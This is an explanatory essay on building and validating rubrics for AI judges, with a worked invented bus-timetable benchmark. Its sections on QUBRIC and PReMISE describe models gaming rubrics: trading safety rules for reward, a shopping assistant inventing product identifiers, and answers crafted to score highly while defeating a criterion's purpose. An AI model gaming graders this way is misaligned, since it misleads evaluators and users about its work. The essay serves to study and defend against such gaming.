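Zhang and colleagues want the resulting criteria to contain the knowledge needed for grading. In their example, the question is why water expands when it freezes. One criterion could require the answer to state that hydrogen bonding causes the expansion, while another could require "a scientifically accurate explanation". The judge can apply the first by checking for that statement, but it has to know the science to apply the second.

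The first criterion is a good substitute for judge capability, but training can make it less effective. A model might learn to mention hydrogen bonding without explaining that the bonds hold the molecules further apart in ice than in liquid water. A sufficiently capable judge could reject that answer under the second criterion, but a less capable one might reward whichever answer sounded most scientific.

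The weights also influence what the model learns. *QUBRIC* combines general criteria, such as safety and factual accuracy, with criteria for the particular question:

reward = 0.3 × share of general criteria met + 0.7 × share of specific criteria met

Both shares depend on the criteria's weights. A critical specific criterion has a weight of 3 and an optional one a weight of 1. Suppose a question has two critical criteria, one optional one and three equally weighted general ones. Meeting a critical criterion adds 0.7 × 3/7, or 0.30, while breaking a general rule subtracts 0.3 × 1/3, or 0.10. The model would gain 0.10 by breaking two general rules to meet one more critical criterion. An evaluator comparing finished answers might accept this trade-off, but training will push the model to make it more often.

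Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a shopping assistant. Its overall helpfulness score was 67.6 after training on specific criteria alone, compared with 55.1 after training on automatic checks. But it also started to recommend the same product more than once and to invent product identifiers, which any customer would notice. Adding general criteria largely fixed these faults, though the helpfulness scores barely reflected the improvement. The overall score rose only to 67.8, and two other helpfulness measures fell slightly.

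The improvement can't all have come from learning to produce answers that a judge scores highly. Qwen3-235B was the judge during training, but Claude Sonnet 4 graded the shopping conversations and two tests of legal and moral reasoning. On a third test, of reasoning about stories, answers are either right or wrong, and the score rose from 64.5 to 68.8. These results come from single runs. They also rely on automatic checks and model judges, so they can't show whether experts would prefer the trained model's answers.

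### High scores for answers that defeat the purpose

A rubric that predicts people's preferences between ordinary answers can still give high marks to an answer that defeats the rubric's purpose. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose policy allows 30 days to return electronics. If the rubric asks only for a helpful, factual and clear answer, a judge may give full marks to a fluent reply that promises 60 days.

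They measured this risk with three roles. For each criterion, one model tried to write an answer that would score highly while violating what the criterion was meant to ensure. The judge scored the answer. A separate verifier, which saw neither the score nor the first model's strategy, then decided whether the answer really did violate the criterion's purpose. The failure rate is:

failure rate = answers that score highly and violate the purpose / all attempts

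Before any repairs, the rate was 46.4%. Every answer in the test came from a deliberate attempt to mislead the judge, so the rate doesn't show how many high-scoring answers are bad in general. It is more relevant to training, which also searches for high scores, although nobody tells the model in training to violate the criterion's purpose.

Roy and colleagues compared reusable rubrics from six methods and found that the rubrics on which judges agreed most were not the hardest to mislead. No method did best on every measure.

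Roy and colleagues then tried two ways to repair the rubrics. The first was to remove criteria on which the answer people preferred too rarely scored higher. Length is a typical example, because two answers often differ in length but people prefer the longer one only about half the time. With the shorter rubrics, the judges' accuracy at predicting people's choices rose from 65.0% to 68.6%.

The second repair made the criteria more specific. Roy and colleagues gave a model examples of the judge's mistakes and had it suggest edits, such as stating when a criterion applies, listing things that should earn no credit, or capping the score of an answer with a serious fault. In the shop example, a cap could stop clear, friendly prose from making up for the false promise. A revised criterion could have at most 150 words and two clauses against gaming. The researchers accepted an edit only if it lowered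 the failure rate on separate test cases without reducing reliability by more than a set amount.

These edits cut the failure rate from 46.4% to 36.0%. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between judges, hardly changed, from 0.531 to 0.519. An evaluator who looked only at agreement would have missed the improvement.

More than a third of the attempts still succeeded, and a model trained on the repaired rubric could find weaknesses that the test had missed. *QUBRIC* writes its criteria before training and doesn't change them afterward. It might be safer to repeat this kind of test during training, have people read some of the highest-scoring answers, and revise the criteria when those answers are worse than their scores suggest.

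## How should an evaluator choose the level of detail?

An evaluator can test a few versions of the rubric on the same pieces of work and keep the coarsest one whose loss of accuracy stays within a margin set in advance. Published studies can suggest which versions to try, but their results vary too much between tasks to replace the test.

An invented benchmark illustrates the steps. AI agents must plan a new bus timetable for a town, given its passenger counts, road map and transport budget. Each agent submits the timetable, the code used to produce it and a short report. The evaluator expects to grade 1,000 submissions over a year, in rounds of 100, and later to add other towns, each with its own rubric.

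### Write down the choices and a reference answer

The evaluator starts with the choices that no judge, however capable, could work out from the submission. These include whether a plan may cut a late bus that only twelve people use, whether a plan that goes slightly over budget fails or just loses points, and how much the report counts compared with the timetable.

Two transport planners can find these choices by grading the same five submissions separately and then comparing their grades. For each disagreement they settle, the evaluator adds a sentence to the rubric stating what they decided.

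A planner also writes a reference answer, which here is a workable timetable with its cost and a note that other timetables may be just as good. For some papers, Starace and colleagues gave their judge similar reference notes, which the agents never saw. Every version of the rubric includes the choices and the reference answer, because the test is about the detail added to them.

### Prepare three versions

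| Version | Written detail | Verdicts per submission |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 200 criteria in ten sections | 200, combined by a fixed rule into a pass or fail for each section |
| Merged | The same 200 criteria | 10, one for each section |
| Short | One or two sentences for each section | 10, one for each section |

The full and merged versions differ only in the number of decisions, and the merged and short versions differ only in how much is written, so the evaluator can separate the two effects. All three versions end with pass/fail verdicts on the same ten items, which the evaluator can compare across versions and with the experts' verdicts.

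### Work out what each version costs

total cost = writing cost + number of works × grading cost per work + cost of wrong grades

Suppose the full rubric takes 40 hours to write and the short one takes 8, at $100 an hour. Grading costs $66 per submission with 200 verdicts, as in *PaperBench*, and $6.60 with ten.

| Version | Writing | Grading 100 works | Total for 100 works | Total for 1,000 works |
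|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $4,000 | $6,600 | $10,600 | $70,000 |
| Merged | $4,000 | $660 | $4,660 | $10,600 |
| Short | $800 | $660 | $1,460 | $7,400 |

These totals leave out the cost of wrong grades. Merging the verdicts saves $5,940 for every 100 works but, like pruning in *PaperBench*, doesn't reduce the work of writing the rubric. The short rubric saves another $3,200 in writing, however many works the evaluator grades. Merging therefore saves more than the shorter rubric only when the evaluator grades at least 54 works.

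Wrong grades can cancel out these savings. Suppose each wrong section verdict costs $100, because the agent's developers either spend an hour looking for a nonexistent fault or miss a real one. Grading a hundred works produces 1,000 section verdicts, so each percentage point of lost accuracy costs $1,000. Merging is then worthwhile if it lowers accuracy by less than 5.9 percentage points.

The short rubric saves $3,200, but any loss of accuracy matters more as the benchmark grows. Over 100 works, the saving makes up for a loss of up to 3.2 points of accuracy relative to the merged version. Over 1,000 works, it makes up for only 0.3 points. A short rubric therefore makes most sense for a benchmark that the evaluator will use once or twice.

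A short rubric also saves no writing if the evaluator writes the full one just to test it. In the bus benchmark, the test can still save writing for the other towns. An evaluator with only one rubric to write could test the short version first and stop there if its grades match the experts' about as well as the experts' grades match one another.

### Set a margin before grading anything

The evaluator rounds 5.9 down and sets the margin at 5 points. A coarser version of the rubric is acceptable if the test can rule out a loss of more than 5 points.

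A small test can easily miss a large difference between two versions, so a result of "no significant difference" isn't enough to approve a rubric. With ten labelled submissions and the assumptions used below, even an 8-point loss would not be statistically significant. If that result were enough, an evaluator could get any rubric approved by testing it on very few submissions.

This mistake is common in a neighbouring field. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had a margin stated in advance. Choosing the margin afterwards would let the evaluator pick the conclusion. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI tutors, all 15 pairs of conditions were equivalent with a margin of 10 points, but only three with a margin of 5.

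When the harm from wrong grades is hard to estimate, the evaluator can base the margin on how much experts differ from one another. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) sets it at a fraction of that variation, such as half. This is sensible if the experts are good, but it makes the margin wide when they disagree a lot, and such disagreement may be a sign that the rubric leaves a choice unsettled.

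The test should also be one-sided, so that a coarser rubric doesn't fail for being more accurate. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether a judge can replace a human annotator, shows the effect of a two-sided test. When the judge had to be no better than people, as well as no worse, the pass rate for a better model fell from 98.4% to 3.0%.

### Calculate how many works to label

Both versions grade the same sections, so only the sections on which they give different verdicts affect the comparison. If one says pass and the other says fail, exactly one of them matches the expert. Singh's formula for the number of paired verdicts is:

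n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

Here *d* is the share of verdicts that differ between the versions, and *m* is the margin. The two constants give a 5% risk of accepting a version whose loss equals the margin, and an 80% chance of accepting one with no loss. Singh presents the formula for a two-sided test, but in that test the chance of accepting a version with no loss is only about 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 raises it back to 80% and requires almost 40% more verdicts.

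The evaluator can estimate *d* before paying any experts by grading a few submissions with both versions and counting the verdicts that differ. If 10% of the verdicts differ and the margin is 5 points, the test needs 248 paired verdicts. Halving the margin would quadruple this number.

With ten sections per submission, 25 submissions might seem to be enough. But mistakes on the same submission tend to be linked, so the number of verdicts has to be multiplied by the same factor as in the earlier model of judge error:

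1 + (k − 1)r

*k* is the number of verdicts per submission, and *r* is how strongly the differences between the two versions correlate across sections of the same submission. The table gives the number of submissions to label when *d* is 10%.

| Margin | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 7 | 18 | 35 |
| 5 points | 25 | 70 | 137 |
| 2 points | 155 | 433 | 851 |

Correlations in real data can be high. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports that this multiplier ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 in an experiment with 13 repeats of each coding task. At 12.4, the 13 repeats gave barely more information than a single run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a similar problem in a reading test with several questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 points when every question was treated as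 independent and 1.34 points when only the passages were.

Treating verdicts on the same answer as independent can make an uncertain result look convincing. When Rao and Callison-Burch added five graded examples to their judge's prompt for chemistry answers, 54 of 819 verdicts changed from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong. A test that treats the verdicts as independent gives p = 0.02. But the verdicts came from only 121 answers, and a correlation of 0.1 between verdicts on the same answer would raise p to about 0.06. For this reason, Rao and Callison-Burch report the improvement without claiming that it is significant.

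The evaluator of the bus benchmark assumes a correlation of 0.2 and labels 70 submissions, ten from each of seven agents. Labeling takes an hour of expert time per submission and costs $7,000 in total. Grading the submissions with all three versions adds about $5,500 per judge, at the prices above. The test would cost more than merging saves in a single round of 100 submissions ($5,940), but less than it saves with 1,000 ($59,400). Someone with only 100 submissions could accept a 10-point margin and label 18, or have experts grade all 100.

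### Collect labels without showing the judge's verdicts

The experts should grade the submissions before they see the judge's decisions. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which AI agents investigate hacked computers, had a security expert grade ten agents' work without seeing the judges' results. The expert used the same rubric as the judges and graded 60 randomly chosen criteria that covered all ten of the benchmark's scenarios. The scales ran from 0 to 3 for finding a problem and from 0 to 2 for planning how to fix it. The expert's scores differed from the judges' average by a mean of only 0.15 points, with a weighted kappa of 0.94.

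This agreement is unusually close. It is also higher than the agreement between the three judges, any two of whom gave the same score in only 72% to 75% of cases. Averaging the judges' scores may have removed some of their individual errors, and the 72% to 75% figure counts only exact matches. There was only one expert, so we can't tell how closely a second would have agreed.

In *RobustMAD* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that detect faulty products, experts saw the judge's score and explanation and said whether they agreed. This is quicker than having experts score independently, but a plausible explanation may persuade an expert who would otherwise have given a different score.

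The sample should consist of randomly chosen whole submissions and include enough bad work. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), models checked sentence pairs from a grammar test, 5.5% of which were flawed. The models agreed with the human majority about 94% to 95% of the time but found only 9% to 20% of the flawed pairs, while a single person found 47%. If nearly all the bus plans pass the section on drivers' breaks, the evaluator should add some that fail it and report the judge's accuracy on them separately.

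*SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity, sampled 200 responses to each of its five kinds of prompt, and three people labelled each response. Agreement was lowest on prompts that hid the request for misconduct, which a single overall figure would not have shown.

### Compare error, bias and ranking

The evaluator runs a weaker and a stronger judge with each version. The results below are invented. The loss is relative to the same judge with the full rubric, and the upper limit is the largest loss that the test can't rule out. Bias is how many more sections per hundred the judge passed than the experts did. The last column shows how many of the 21 pairs of agents the judge ranked in the same order as the experts.

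| Judge and version | Accuracy | Loss | Upper limit | Bias | Agent pairs in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, full | 88% | – | – | +2 | 20 |
| Stronger, merged | 87% | 1 | 4.3 | +2 | 20 |
| Stronger, short | 85% | 3 | 6.3 | +6 | 19 |
| Weaker, full | 84% | – | – | +4 | 19 |
| Weaker, merged | 78% | 6 | 10.9 | +11 | 17 |
| Weaker, short | 72% | 12 | 16.9 | +15 | 15 |

To get the upper limit, the evaluator adds 1.645 standard errors to the loss. The standard error is 2 points for the stronger judge and 3 for the weaker one, whose verdicts changed more often between versions.

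The evaluator keeps the merged version with the stronger judge, because the upper limit on its loss, 4.3 points, is within the 5-point margin. The short version does not qualify yet, because its true loss could be as large as 6.3 points, even though the observed loss of 3 points is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.13). If the true loss is 3 points, the evaluator would need about 433 labelled submissions for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 5.

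Improving the short rubric may be easier. If most of the extra mistakes are in the section on drivers' breaks, the rubric may just be missing the legal limit on driving time, which takes one sentence to add. The evaluator then has to test the new version on different submissions, since a rubric adjusted to fit these 70 will look better on them than it really is. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compares even informal adjustments like this to cheating.

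Merging verdicts lowered the weaker judge's score by 5 points more than the stronger judge's, a positive interaction. An evaluator who later switches to a weaker judge to save money will therefore need the full rubric. Even at a fifth of the stronger judge's price per verdict, the weaker judge would then cost $13.20 per submission, twice as much as the stronger judge with merged verdicts, and be less accurate.

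Bias should have its own column because a judge can agree closely with experts and still get a comparison wrong. Arawjo gives a simulated example in which new instructions make an assistant's feedback shorter and 1.5 points better out of 25. The judge favours long answers, so its scores fall slightly, by 0.08 points. Yet its scores still agree closely with human scores, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83.

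Two judges can also rank agents in the same order but disagree about how far apart they are. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade three research systems. Both ranked the systems in the same order, and Gemini cost about a sixth as much. But the gap between the top two systems was statistically significant with Claude (p = 0.003) and not with Gemini (p = 0.219). An evaluator who wants to announce a winner needs to check that gap. Ten submissions per agent is also a small sample for a ranking. *ProactBench* (2026) had about four items for each combination of model and situation, and did not estimate the judge's agreement with people for individual models.

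### Keep using the expert labels

Evaluators often discard expert labels once a judge has passed its test, as *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) points out. They can use the labels to correct the judge's bias in every later comparison instead. Arawjo recommends this however high the agreement is, and gives a formula for how many expert labels the combination is worth:

effective labels = L / [1 − ρ²(1 − L/N)]

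*L* is the number of works with expert labels, *N* is the total number of works, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. With 70 labelled submissions out of 1,000 and a ρ² of 0.6, the result is about 158, so the judge more than doubles the value of the experts' work, but its 1,000 grades are worth far less than 1,000 expert grades. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if it is below 0.2. The labels should also cover at least 30 works for each condition in the comparison, so ten labelled works per agent would be too few to compare two agents this way.

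### Warning signs

Some problems show up in ordinary use, before the evaluator has any new labels.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all scores are close together | The judge can't tell good work from bad, often because it has no reference answer | Grade a blank submission, the reference answer and some deliberately damaged copies of it |
| Many works tie | The scale has too few levels, or nearly every work meets the same criteria | Ask experts to rank some tied works, then add criteria for the differences they mention |
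| Judges agree with one another but not with experts | The experts follow a convention that the rubric leaves out | Add graded examples, or see whether untrained people make the same mistakes with the rubric |
| Grades change when the prompt is reworded | A criterion has more than one reasonable meaning, or the task is too hard for the judge | Settle the meaning with an expert, then try a stronger judge |

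These are only the likely causes. Scores may also be close together because the submissions are equally good, so the evaluator should include damaged copies of them. If the judge gives the damaged copies the same scores as the originals, the problem is in the grading.

### When to repeat the test

The evaluator should repeat the test whenever the judge model changes, even for a minor update. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen model's scores were higher by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. It still wrote a different, specific explanation for each proposal, so someone who read only the explanations would not have noticed the problem. Rewording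 the prompt restored some of the variation in its scores.

A full test after every update would be expensive, so Zhang and Yang propose a check that takes about 200 calls on a fixed set of works. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the evaluator should not use it. If it reorders the works more than repeated runs of the old judge do, the evaluator has to regrade the earlier works before comparing them with new ones. If its scores are only consistently higher or lower, a simple conversion of the old scores is enough. In the bus benchmark, regrading 20 labelled submissions with the old and new judges would cost $264.

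New agents can also make an old test of the judge unreliable. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) shows that a judge can give different scores to two equally good versions of an agent if it makes different mistakes on each. A judge tested on bus plans with obvious faults may miss the subtler faults in a later agent's plans. The evaluator should therefore have experts label some submissions from each new generation of agents, and do so more often if developers have started to train agents on the judge's grades.
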